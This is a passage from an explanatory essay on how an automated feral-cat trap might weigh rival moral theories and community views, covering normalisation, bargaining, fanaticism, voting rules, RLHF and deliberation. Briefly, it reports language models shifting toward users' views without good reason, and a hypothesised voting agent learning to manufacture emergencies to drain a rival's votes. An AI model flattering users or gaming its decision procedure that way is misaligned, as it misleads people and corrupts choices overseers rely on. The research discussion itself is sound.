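The species theory's scores have a mean of −33.3 and a standard deviation of 20.5, and the animal theory's have a mean of −15.7 and a standard deviation of 18.7. The normalised scores for "kill", "capture" and "record only" are 1.14, 0.16 and −1.30 under the species theory, and −1.41, 0.57 and 0.84 under the animal theory. The credence-weighted totals are 0.12, 0.33 and −0.44, so the system chooses "capture". Multiplying the animal theory's scores by 10 also multiplies their standard deviation by 10, so the totals don't change. The system would switch to killing if the credence in the species theory rose above 0.67, and to recording only if it fell below about 0.15.

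Part of the case for variance comes from applying Lockhart's method across all possible decisions. Someone might be 99 percent confident in a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion people living in agony, and give 1 percent to a theory on which every lie is absolutely wrong. Lockhart's method sets the two theories' worst outcomes equal, which makes a lie as bad as the 10 billion lives of agony. Even at 1 percent confidence in the second theory, she may not lie to a murderer to save her family. Equalizing variance instead reduces the influence of a theory that puts almost every act at one of two extremes. MacAskill's group also reports proofs that equal variance gives each theory equal influence, on two separate definitions of influence.

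Giving each theory equal influence has a drawback when there are only two options, because each theory's normalised scores are then 1 and −1, whatever the original scores were. If the reserve's system could only kill or record, it would always follow the likelier theory, as it would under My Favourite Theory, even if the choice mattered far more according to the other theory.

### An option that neither theory favours

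Now suppose the managers could also drop poison bait from aircraft, which would kill 1,000 animals and leave a 12 percent chance of losing the mammal. Adding this option makes the system switch to killing the cats, although it should make no difference, because both theories rank baiting below "kill". Normalisation now gives "kill" a score of 0.74, "capture" 0.18 and baiting −0.21.

This happens because baiting widens the spread of the animal theory's scores. "Kill" causes 37 more deaths than "capture". Before baiting was added, 37 deaths came to almost two standard deviations, which was enough to outweigh the species theory's preference for killing. The 1,000 deaths from baiting raise the standard deviation from 18.7 to 427, so 37 deaths now come to less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The spread of the species theory's scores hardly changes, because its score for baiting is close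 to its score for "kill". In the earlier formula, normalisation sets w at 0.73 without baiting and at 0.03 with it. The system now kills if the designer's credence in the species theory is above 0.08.

Variance normalisation violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that adding an option never changes the choice between existing ones. The designer could delete any option that all her theories rank below another, which would remove baiting here. But if baiting left a 9 percent chance of loss instead of 12, the species theory would rank it first and she could not delete it. "Kill" would still score higher than "capture", 0.71 to 0.16, and baiting would be second to last.

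The designer could avoid the problem by calculating the spread over all conceivable options instead of only the available ones. MacAskill's group tentatively rejects this because nobody can list all conceivable options. In elections, rules that violate independence give voters a reason to misreport their preferences. The group gives this concern less weight here because moral theories aren't voters who can misreport. But people write the list of options, so a contractor who wanted the traps to kill could get that result by adding baiting to the list, without changing the designer's credences.

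Dividing an option in two causes a smaller version of the same problem. If the system could kill by day or by night, with identical results, and the designer counted these as separate options, the credence threshold for killing would fall from 0.67 to 0.66. MacAskill and his co-authors solve this by giving each option a size, so that the two halves together count for as much as the original. Somebody then has to choose the sizes, and giving baiting a small enough size would prevent the switch to killing.

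### The trolley experiments

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) turned these ideas into working programs in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Ecoffet and Lehman gave each moral theory its own reward, fixed the credence in each theory in advance, and had the program find a compromise.

They tested it on trolley problems in small grid worlds. A trolley moves one square at a time towards a group of X people, where X varies. If the program's character is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley hits one bystander instead. The utilitarian score is −1 for hitting the bystander and −X for hitting the group. The deontological score counts only harm the character causes, so it is −1 for hitting the bystander and 0 for letting the trolley hit the group.

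The first method, *Nash voting*, treats the theories as rival players with equal budgets of votes. At each step, every player uses part of its budget to vote for or against the possible actions. The program multiplies each player's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. The players learn their strategies by competing with each other. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

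Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence determined the action in the classic trolley problem, whether X was 2 or far larger, because neither player had any reason to save votes. When the program faced two trolley problems in a row with a single voting budget, the stakes had some effect on its choices, since a player could save votes for a second problem that might matter more.

It also failed to compromise. In another version, the character could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. The scores were:

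| Theory | Push the man | Divert towards two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never chose to divert the trolley, although that is the obvious compromise when X is large and the credences are close. The program did sometimes divert it if the players didn't know during training which theory they were up against. In the reserve, Nash voting would choose killing, because the species theory's player could outvote the other.

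The second method, *variance voting*, removes strategy from the voting. The program learns Q, the total future score that each theory gives to an action, and chooses the action with the highest value of

sum over theories of credence × (Q − the theory's mean Q) / (the theory's standard deviation)

Ecoffet and Lehman averaged the variance of each theory's scores over all the situations the program met, so a choice with unusually high stakes for one theory could still count for more. With this method, called variance voting, the program's decision in the classic trolley problem depended on how many people were at risk, and in the version with three options it chose the compromise.

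It failed when they added a "doomsday" button that harmed a great many people. Pressing the button scored −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one, and the program never pressed it. But adding the button made the program let the trolley hit the group in many cases where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley. As with baiting in the reserve, one terrible option increased the spread of one theory's scores, which reduced that theory's influence on the choice among the other options. The button did not affect Nash voting.

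This was more than a programming mistake, because the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no deterministic voting system with three or more options can satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives and always respect unanimous preferences without making one voter a dictator. Variance voting respects unanimity but violates independence. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, without proving it, that Nash voting satisfies independence but doesn't always respect unanimity. They also worry that a player in Nash voting might learn to create emergencies that exhaust its rival's votes.

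The experiments tested ways of combining scores that the researchers had supplied themselves. No deontologist has established, for example, that pushing a man is four times as bad as diverting a trolley. But Ecoffet and Lehman trained the program under many different credences, so its credences can be adjusted later without retraining. This would be useful to a trap owner who changed her mind.

### Theories that bargain

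Another proposal is the *moral parliament*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2009. Imaginary delegates represent each theory in proportion to its credence and negotiate over what to do. Of 100 delegates, 60 would represent the species theory, and in a simple vote they would choose "kill" every time. Bostrom therefore had the delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, although the option with the most votes would actually win.

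In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) instead model the theories as traders. Each theory's representative owns a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory, and the representatives make any deal that benefits them both. Suppose an agency runs ten reserves like the invented one. Without a deal, the species representative would kill in her six reserves and the animal representative would only record in his four. The average scores would be −30 on the species theory and −25.2 on the animal theory. This outcome is called the *disagreement point*.

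Capturing in all ten reserves would give −30 and −5, which is no worse for the species representative and far better for the animal representative. But she gains nothing from that deal and can ask for more. Kaczmarek and his co-authors use a solution from the mathematician John Nash, which selects the deal with the largest product of gains:

(species score − species score without a deal) × (animal score − animal score without a deal)

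Killing in three reserves and capturing in seven gives scores of −24 and −16.1. The gains are 6 and 9.1, and their product, 54.6, is the highest for any division of the ten reserves.

A single reserve can't be divided, so the representatives divide the chances in a lottery instead. The best deal is then a 27 percent chance of killing and a 73 percent chance of capturing. The designer can run the lottery or choose the likelier option, capture. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave this choice open. In a trolley case where the credence in pushing a man to his death is 10 percent, one of the three co-authors finds randomising plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". People would probably disagree in the same way about a trap that chose at random whether to poison a cat.

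Bargaining avoids both of the earlier problems. Multiplying one theory's scores by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the best deal stays the same, and neither representative would propose baiting when both prefer killing. The table shows the result of each method in a single reserve. For bargaining, this is the more likely option.

| Method | Original settings | Animal scores × 10 | Baiting added |
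|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Kill | Kill | Kill |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Capture | Record only | Capture |
| Variance normalisation | Capture | Capture | Kill |
| Bargaining | Capture | Capture | Capture |

However, a good compromise can score lower on average than another option. In another case from the paper, a mine is flooding with ten giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. The decision-maker thinks two views are equally likely to be right: Peter Singer's, on which a canary counts as much as a giraffe, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much. Saving the canaries scores 20 on Singer's view and 5 on Kagan's. Leaving both shafts alone saves some of the animals in each, which Kaczmarek and his co-authors score at 16 for Singer and 8 for Kagan. The bargainers leave the shafts alone because both prefer that to a coin toss between their favourite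 options. Saving the canaries has the higher average score, 12.5 against 12, so anyone who accepts that the two views' scores share a common unit should probably save the canaries.

Bargaining also depends on how many decisions the designer considers together, which Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt call the problem of *small worlds*. If she takes the ten reserves one at a time and always picks the more likely option, the system captures in all ten, but if she takes them together, it kills in three. Kaczmarek and his co-authors answer that a person should consider whatever plans she can decide on at the time. This works reasonably well for humans, who can't plan a whole lifetime at once. But software can plan for hundreds of reserves together, so whether it kills an animal could depend on how much computing power it has.

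### When a tiny credence takes over

Another weakness of expected choiceworthiness is *fanaticism*: a theory with very little credence can control every decision if its scores are large enough. Suppose the designer is 99 percent sure of the species theory and gives 1 percent to a theory that scores each animal killed at −1,000. The average is about −430 for "kill", −80 for "capture" and −59 for "record only", so the system would choose "record only" because of a theory she gives 1 percent. If she then moved a tenth of a percentage point of credence from the species theory to a third theory that scored the mammal's extinction at minus a billion, the system would switch back to "kill".

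In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) describe a firefighting robot that can either save a person it sees in one room or open another room that may hold four people. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, which favours the second room by one point, and 0.01 in a deontological theory, which favours the first by 9,000. If it maximises expected choiceworthiness, weighting each theory's scores by its credence in that theory, it goes to the first room. They call a method fanatical at a given level of credence if, for any initial set of theories and options, it is possible to add theories whose total credence is no higher than that level and which then determine the ranking. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical at every level, however low.

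Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements. The *trimmed mean* averages the scores for each option after dropping the most extreme ones, up to a set share of credence at each end. Trimming 10 percent would remove the deontological theory from the robot's calculation. The *highest median* uses the middle score, weighted by credence, and is never fanatical. But once one theory has a credence above a half, the others have no effect on the result, so the robot would kill in the reserve for the same reason as under My Favourite Theory. Szabo and colleagues accept that this may be too serious a drawback and favour a moderate amount of trimming.

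Trimming makes more sense when credences measure how widely a society supports each theory than when they are one person's estimates of the chance that each theory is true. The credences in this proposal are meant to measure support, and a society could fairly object if 1 percent of its members always got their way. But if a credence is an estimate of the chance that a theory is true, 1 percent is harder to ignore, because people take a 1 percent chance of disaster seriously in other contexts. A demolition crew, for example, would check a building again if they thought there was a 1 percent chance that someone was inside.

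According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have two standard ways to avoid fanaticism, and both have drawbacks. One is to ignore small enough probabilities, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and many small risks can add up to a large one. The other is to cap how much can be at stake. The value of saving one more animal must then shrink towards zero as the number already saved grows, even though that animal has just as much to lose.

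There is also an argument for a form of fanaticism. Suppose a ranger can either save one of 1,000 bettongs, chosen at random, or take a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving them all and giving each a slightly better life. Each bettong has the same chance of survival either way and would live slightly better if saved under the second plan, so the second plan seems better for each of them. With a million or a billion bettongs, the same reasoning favors giving up a certain rescue for a tiny chance of an enormous one.

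Variance normalisation and bargaining avoid the problem because their results do not depend on the size of a theory's numbers. With 1 percent credence in the extreme theory, a system using variance normalisation would kill animals in the reserve. This insensitivity to size is a drawback when the numbers are large for a good reason. If the animal theory is true and killing 42 animals is a moral disaster, neither method lets the designer account for that in a single decision.

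### Where do the credences come from?

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a designer could set the credence for each ethical theory by using her own beliefs or by surveying the people affected. But a survey measures moral disagreement. A designer who learns that 60 percent of a town supports the species theory doesn't necessarily have a 0.6 credence in it, because she might think the town is mistaken.

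In this reserve, she doesn't need a precise credence in the species theory, as long as she can rule out very low and very high values. With the original three settings, "capture" wins for any credence between 0.14 and 0.65 if she averages the scores as they stand, between 0.15 and 0.67 if she normalises them, and between about 0.10 and 0.72 if she takes the likelier result of a bargain.

Some later work on machines replaces the single fixed credence. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) puts the theories in an order of priority, with ties allowed, instead of giving them numbers. This spares the designer from inventing a credence, but she still has to decide which theory comes first. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, let credences vary with the circumstances and even with the action. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient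 or a store of insulin in a country under blockade. The robot starts with 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Its small computer can't predict how long the blockade will last, so they multiply its credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 when it assesses the insulin, and rescale so that the credences add up to 1:

utilitarianism = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4) ≈ 0.13

For the patient, whose rescue is easy to predict, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

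This can lead the robot to choose an action that all its theories rank lower. In a second example, one theory scores the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0, while the other scores them at 4 and 3, so both favour the insulin. But the adjusted credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin, and 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient. The weighted averages are then 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, individual departments admitted women at higher rates than men, yet the university admitted men at a higher rate overall, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into.

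They conclude that the reversal is not a fault in the method. The Berkeley case suggests that it is, because the departmental figures were a better guide than the overall figure, which misled people. Suppose nobody can count the animals that aerial baiting kills in the reserve, so the designer multiplies her credence in the animal theory by 0.01 when she assesses baiting. Baiting then scores about −18.5, higher than both "capture" and "kill", although both theories rank it below "kill". The system would favour baiting because the animals it kills are hard to count. Uncertainty about how many animals will die is factual, so the designer should include it in the forecast and not change her credence in the theory.

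A designer may also be unsure which method for handling moral uncertainty is right. If she assigns credences to the methods, she needs a further method to combine them, and so on. Weatherson considers this regress fatal to the whole project. Philip Trammell has shown that, under fairly strong assumptions, the higher levels eventually converge on the best option. A designer can't count on those assumptions, and will probably have to stop at some level and choose a method.

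### Can a rule against killing enter the average?

Breaking Regan's rule that nobody may kill one animal to benefit others has no obvious score. If the designer scores a forbidden killing at minus infinity, any credence above zero in Regan's theory rules out "kill", whatever the benefit. If the rule also covers accidental deaths, "capture" scores minus infinity too, and so does "record only" if there is any chance that the ranger who services the camera will run over a lizard. Every setting then averages minus infinity, so the designer can't use the average to choose between them.

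She could instead compare the settings first by their chance of breaking the rule and use other values only to break ties. But she would then have to accept any loss, including the mammal's extinction, to reduce that chance by one in a billion. A more flexible approach caps the value of everything else. In the encyclopedia's example, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 points, and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. No benefit can then justify a killing that is certain to happen, but a large enough benefit can justify a risk of up to 10 percent. This gives the rule a finite score, though it has the usual drawbacks of a cap.

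Normalisation can handle a rule that only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, but the rule is then no longer absolute. If a ban on deliberate killing replaces the animal theory, scoring "kill" at −1 and the other two settings at 0, the system captures under the same credences. If her credence in the species theory rises above 0.69, the system kills, even though she still gives nearly a third of her credence to a theory that never permits it.

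Making the ban stricter can even cause the system to switch from capturing cats to poisoning them. Suppose the ban also forbids "capture", because a few animals die in the traps. "Kill" and "capture" then both score −1 under the ban, so it no longer gives the system any reason to prefer capturing to killing. The normalised totals are 0.40 for "kill", −0.19 for "capture" and −0.21 for "record only", so the system chooses "kill".

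A bargain would treat the ban on deliberate killing as a goal of minimising killing, which the ban's supporters may not recognise as their view. Across the ten reserves, the ban's representative would agree to killing in three to prevent it in three others. That is a good deal for someone who wants as little killing as possible, but Regan's rule forbids taking part in any killing.

The designer can keep the rule intact by removing it from the calculation and programming it as a limit that no score can override. The system will then behave as if she were certain of a theory she gives a credence of 0.4.

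## How should the views of people who disagree be combined?

Suppose the designer is certain that saving the mammal justifies poisoning cats, and the people who live around the reserve are just as certain of other views. The methods for handling moral uncertainty give her no reason to compromise, because her credence in her own theory is 1. But she may still owe them a compromise, because they pay for the reserve, their pets wander into it, and they have to live with what the machine does there. Similarly, someone can be sure that her religion is true and still think she has no right to choose the prayers at a public school.

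If she compromises for reasons like these, the number of people on each side matters because it affects what is fair and what people will tolerate, though it doesn't show who is right. Nathan (2026), in *Attitudes towards cat management in Aotearoa New Zealand*, describes support in the government's consultation for targeting feral cats as "overwhelming", which is some reason to expect the policy to last.

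Votes can be good evidence on questions of fact. If 101 rangers look at a blurred photograph, and each has a 60 percent chance of telling correctly whether it shows a cat, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. This works only if each ranger is right more often than not and the rangers make their mistakes independently. Nobody can check whether people are right more often than not about what a cat's life is worth, and their mistakes are probably not independent, because people pick up moral views from the same families, churches and workplaces. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists accuracy on factual questions, fairness and wider acceptance among the benefits of consulting more people about an AI system. Only fairness and acceptance clearly apply to the question of whether to kill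 cats for conservation.

### Three groups and one machine

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns several people's rankings into one decision. Suppose the people around the invented reserve rank its three settings like this:

| Group | Share | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation volunteers | 45% | Kill | Capture | Record only |
| Animal advocates | 35% | Record only | Capture | Kill |
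| Pet owners | 20% | Capture | Record only | Kill |

Under *plurality voting*, each person names one option and the most popular wins, so the machine is set to kill. Yet "kill" would lose a two-way vote against either of the other settings, because 55 percent of people would rather capture than kill and 55 percent would rather only record than kill. "Capture" would also beat "record only", by 65 percent to 35.

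*Instant runoff* removes the option with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. Here it removes "capture", the pet owners' votes go to "record only", and the machine takes photographs. The *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. For every 100 voters, "capture" gets 120 points and the others get 90 each, so the machine captures the animal. The same ballots can therefore produce any of the three settings, depending on the voting rule, so an agency's promise to "let the community decide" does not settle what the machine will do.

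Comparing the options in pairs seems the fairest approach when one option beats all the others, as "capture" does here, but a change in one group's ranking can leave no overall winner. Suppose the animal advocates decide that a night of panic in a cage is crueller than a quick death, so they now rank "record only" first, "kill" second and "capture" last. "Kill" then beats "capture" by 80 to 20, "capture" beats "record only" by 65 to 35, and "record only" beats "kill" by 55 to 45. Because each option loses to one of the others, whoever chairs the meeting can get any result by choosing which two options to put to a vote first. Starting with "kill" against "capture" leads to "record only", starting with "capture" against "record only" leads to "kill", and starting with "record only" against "kill" leads to "capture".

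Each group's own ranking is coherent. Before the change, all three groups ranked the settings along a line from most to least forceful, liking a setting less the further it was from their favourite. When everyone's ranking fits the same line in this way, majority preferences can't form a cycle. The advocates now prefer both ends of the line to the middle, because they are judging by how much a caged cat suffers as well as by how much people interfere.

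### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem limits votes among people just as it limits votes among moral theories. As Conitzer and colleagues set it out, a rule for turning people's rankings into a group ranking has to work whatever rankings they hold, and it has to meet these conditions:

- The group ranking covers every option and contains no circles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
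- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, only a dictatorship meets all of these conditions. In a dictatorship, whenever one particular person prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B, whatever anyone else thinks. Majority voting in pairs breaks the condition that the group's ranking must not go in circles. Instant runoff, the Borda count and variance normalisation break the independence condition, which requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how people compare those two.

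Breaking the independence condition can have silly results. In an example from Conitzer's group, 52 percent of diners prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly, and the Indian restaurant wins a plurality vote with 48 percent. At the reserve, listing two poisons separately could split the 45 percent of volunteers who favor poison into groups of 25 and 20 percent, and "record only" would win with 35 percent.

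Arrow's theorem shows that every rule short of dictatorship must break one of the theorem's conditions for some set of rankings. People may not actually have those rankings, so the theorem does not rule out fair group decisions. With the original ballots, "capture" beat both alternatives without a dictator. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that the independence condition is the one to relax, which leaves many usable rules. The agency should at least choose among them before it sees the ballots.

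A related theorem, by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, shows that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences. In the first plurality vote, for example, the advocates would have done better to name "capture", which would then have won with 55 percent.

### Asking how much people care

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. If people can also report how strongly they feel, another economist's theorem points to a definite kind of rule. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain John Harsanyi's result before arguing against building AI on it. Suppose each person's preferences fit a numerical utility function and the AI's choices do too. Suppose also that everyone shares the same factual beliefs, and that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Its utility function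 must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Suppose the volunteers score "kill", "capture" and "record only" at 100, 60 and 0, the advocates at 0, 40 and 100, and the pet owners at 0, 100 and 70. Weighted by each group's share, the totals are 45, 61 and 49, so the machine captures the cat. If somebody decides to count the volunteers' scores double because they have given years to saving the mammal, the totals become 90, 88 and 49, and the machine kills the cat. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, on the ground that an impartial person would imagine having an equal chance of being anyone. But equal weights are meaningful only if 100 points represent as much concern for a volunteer as for an advocate. The assumption of shared beliefs also fails badly in conservation, where people disagree about whether killing cats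 reduces their number.

People who report how strongly they hold a view can exaggerate. Conitzer's group describes three evaluators rating a chatbot's answer. One thinks it deserves a 3, and the other two give it a 6. The first can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0 instead of 3. Using the median removes this incentive, because the median is 6 either way.

The designer could use the median to set w, the weight on each animal the system kills. Suppose the volunteers want 0.1, the pet owners 2 and the advocates 50. The average is about 18, at which the original system would only record. The median is 2, at which it would capture. If the advocates named 5,000, the average would rise to about 1,750 but the median would still be 2. Somebody who shares Regan's view could name infinity, which would make the average useless but wouldn't change the median. That person would still be outvoted,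 but the median could include their answer. The method works because w is a single number, but it can't handle the advocates' preference for both extremes over the middle.

### The voting rule inside a language model

Companies that train language models already combine people's judgements, often without deliberately choosing a rule. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a program learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the company trains the model to produce answers that the program scores highly. When the people disagree, this amounts to a Borda count, as both Conitzer's and Zhi-Xuan's groups report. Near-duplicate options can distort a Borda count, and a chatbot's candidate answers are often near-duplicates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys a growing body of proofs about which training methods violate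 which of the conditions that voting theorists care about.

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule for combining views openly. A developer could have a jury rank the same answers and combine the rankings by a published rule before training begins. They also propose training a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then simulating a vote among them each time the system responds. If a trap's software relied on a model trained in the usual way, its decisions would reflect a voting rule that nobody at the reserve had chosen, and the advocates could not find out how they had been outvoted.

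### Bargains, vetoes, borders and lotteries

The groups could negotiate instead of voting. If they fail to agree, the existing situation usually continues, whereas the designer chooses the fallback when imaginary delegates bargain on behalf of moral theories. If the machine will only record until everyone signs, the advocates already have their first choice and no reason to concede anything. The same is true of the volunteers if the machine is already killing cats. Unlike the imaginary delegates, people can also bring other issues into the bargain. The volunteers might offer to pay for neutering the town's strays, which some advocates might value more than stopping the machine.

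A veto protects people from the outcome they find worst. With the original rankings, the volunteers would veto "record only", the other two groups would veto "kill", and "capture" would survive. After the advocates change their minds, the three groups together veto every setting, so the machine keeps doing whatever it was already doing. Vetoes work better when they are narrow. Zhi-Xuan's group suggests letting copyright holders veto an AI's use of their work even if most users would enjoy it. Similarly, the agency could let a pet owner forbid an armed device within a certain distance of her house, which would have little effect on the volunteers.

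Another way to avoid outvoting anyone is to divide the territory. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that groups might have separate AI systems, much as a party of diners might split up and go to different restaurants. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to form the groups. Each person states their values and how far they will concede, and the method links people whose values are close enough to share an agreement. In tests on data from two surveys, these agreements were much closer to people's own values than a single consensus was. This is unsurprising, since people in like-minded groups have less to concede.

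Suppose the agency runs 20 reserves like the invented one and divides them in proportion to the vote, so that the machines kill cats in nine, capture them in four and only record them in seven. On average, 6.3 reserves would lose the mammal and the machines would kill 398 animals. Capturing in all 20 would lose the mammal in 6 reserves and kill 100 animals. The division is worse for both the mammal and the other animals, although it gives every group some reserves of its own. Cats would also walk from the reserves that spare them into the ones that kill them. And an advocate who thinks killing cats is wrong objects to it in other groups' reserves too, much as opponents of the death penalty object to executions in other countries.

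A lottery gives each setting a chance equal to its share of the vote. Nobody gains by lying, because voting for anything other than your favourite makes your favourite less likely to be chosen. But on average, a lottery has the same poor results as dividing the reserves. Conitzer's group thinks randomness may suit chatbots, since a model that always gives the same answer to a controversial question leaves out the other side. A chatbot can give the other answer to the next person who asks, but killing a cat is irreversible.

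### Deliberation with a machine as mediator

Discussion, unlike voting and bargaining, can change people's views. The advocates' new ranking could well change, because it rests partly on a claim about what cats go through in cages. If a vet showed them that cats settle quickly in a covered trap, they might go back to ranking "capture" second, and the circle would disappear.

Discussion is slow, and confident speakers tend to dominate it. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a language model as a mediator. People write down their opinions on a political or social question, and the model drafts statements that the whole group might endorse, then revises them in response to the group's criticisms. The study's 5,734 participants generally preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them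 clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, but Tessler and colleagues found no such change when people only read one another's opinions.

This is good evidence that a machine can write statements people like and that the process can bring them closer together, but not that it moves them towards the truth, since a group can also converge on a mistake. A more practical problem for the reserve is that all three groups would probably support "We should protect the mammal while keeping suffering to a minimum", but an engineer couldn't derive a setting from it. Deliberation would help more if the mediator had to finish with a value for w or a choice among the three settings, but that would make agreement harder to reach.

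Later commentators are cautious. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that people have speculated about AI mediation tools far more than they have tested them. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships that deliberation depends on. An advocate and a volunteer who have argued face to face may trust each other to keep a bargain, but using AI to refine a joint statement may not build the same trust.

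A simpler tool, Pol.is, has people vote on one another's short statements. It maps the groups that form and picks out statements on which otherwise opposed groups agree, according to Complex Conversations' *Digital democracy in Aotearoa New Zealand*. Unlike a mediator, it doesn't need to write anything on the participants' behalf.

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) proposes a "moral council" of software agents within the machine that represent the stakeholders and exchange arguments, because the researchers didn't want to settle moral questions by majority poll. In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The parents' agent argues for telling only the parents, the law's agent argues for calling the police, and the teenager's agent suggests that the smoking may be medical. The program rejects the medical argument when its sensors contradict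 it, which seems a sensible way to handle factual claims. That leaves two sets of arguments, one for calling the police and one against. To choose between them, the program uses a ranking of values that the researchers assume somebody has already supplied. The ranking in this example puts legality first, and under one of the two methods the researchers consider, the program calls the police.

### Rules that nobody could reasonably reject

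Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that adding up preferences is the wrong goal for AI. They propose a *contractualist* approach, in which people negotiate standards for each kind of system and developers build the system to follow them, as a self-driving car follows the rules of the road. They lean towards the more demanding version of this approach, in which developers must be able to justify the standards to every stakeholder "on grounds that none can reasonably reject".

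One argument for contractualism is that people will agree on rules more easily than on a complete scale of values. This is plausible, since a volunteer and an advocate who could never agree on w might both accept "never fire at an animal wearing a collar". Contractualism also doesn't depend on any company or agency being impartially benevolent, because self-interested parties can gain from a shared rule.

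The test is harder to apply to the killing itself, because advocates will reject a rule that permits it, volunteers will reject a rule that bans it, and neither side seems unreasonable. T. M. Scanlon, the philosopher who proposed the test, would compare how heavy a burden each rule puts on the people who object to it. But the volunteers are mostly objecting to what happens to the mammals, and the advocates to what happens to the cats. Scanlon's theory has trouble giving objections on behalf of others their proper weight, and it's also unclear who could speak for the animals.

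Zhi-Xuan's group suggests several options for when people can't agree. A system could follow the rules that people would hypothetically agree to. People could run separate systems where these do little harm to others. Where the harm is serious, people may still negotiate minimal safety standards to avoid the worst outcomes. Separate systems don't help here, because the dispute is about harm to others. Hypothetical agreement is more useful, but the designer has to guess what the advocates would have conceded, and she might guess in her own favor.

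*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) defends shortcuts of this sort on the grounds that no system can bring people together to deliberate before each decision. Instead, a system should approximate the agreement they would reach, using methods that take little time or computation, as people often do. A Felixer has only a second or two before the cat passes, so its approximation would have to be a fixed rule.

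In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object that negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. They would first require an AI to be competent, accurate, honest and lawful, and let it adapt to different people's values only within those limits. These requirements would stop the managers from hiding the number of pets they had poisoned. They wouldn't settle whether to poison feral cats where the law allows it, because a machine could be honest and competent whether or not it poisoned them.

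### Showing the disagreement

Research on *pluralistic alignment* tries to preserve disagreement in what an AI does instead of averaging it away. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) review 70 papers from this and related fields and distinguish three aims. A model might present the range of views people hold, adopt a particular view on request, or give each answer as often as a population does. A model that matches the whole population can still be badly wrong about groups within it. In their example, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large group support an option, and a model that swaps the two figures still gets the correct overall figure of 50 percent.

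Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that it isn't enough for a model's answers to match the spread of people's opinions. A chatbot used by everyone around the reserve could tell the volunteers that killing is justified and the advocates that it isn't. Its answers as a whole would match the town's opinions, but nobody would have heard an opposing view. They want a model to say that its view is one of several, point out conflicts between values, and change its position only when someone gives it a reason. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both shifted towards the user's view on contested questions and rarely gave good grounds for doing so. Newer models may do better.

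Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a system should stop giving confident one-shot answers when legitimate stakeholders disagree. They wrote 91 prompts involving conflicts between goals, disagreements between people, or missing information. Only 13.7 percent of the responses from four models dealt with the difficulty openly, or 27.2 percent counting partial successes. They chose the prompts to expose this weakness, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary use.

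A chatbot should present disagreement when its users will make the decision themselves. But a Felixer must either fire or hold fire, even if it can report how many people object to killing the cat. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) point out in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* that any way of handling a situation leads to some outcome, and that presenting both sides can't resolve every dilemma. Holding fire gives the advocates what they want. Wu and Bodhwani likewise accept that aggregation can be useful when a system must choose an action.

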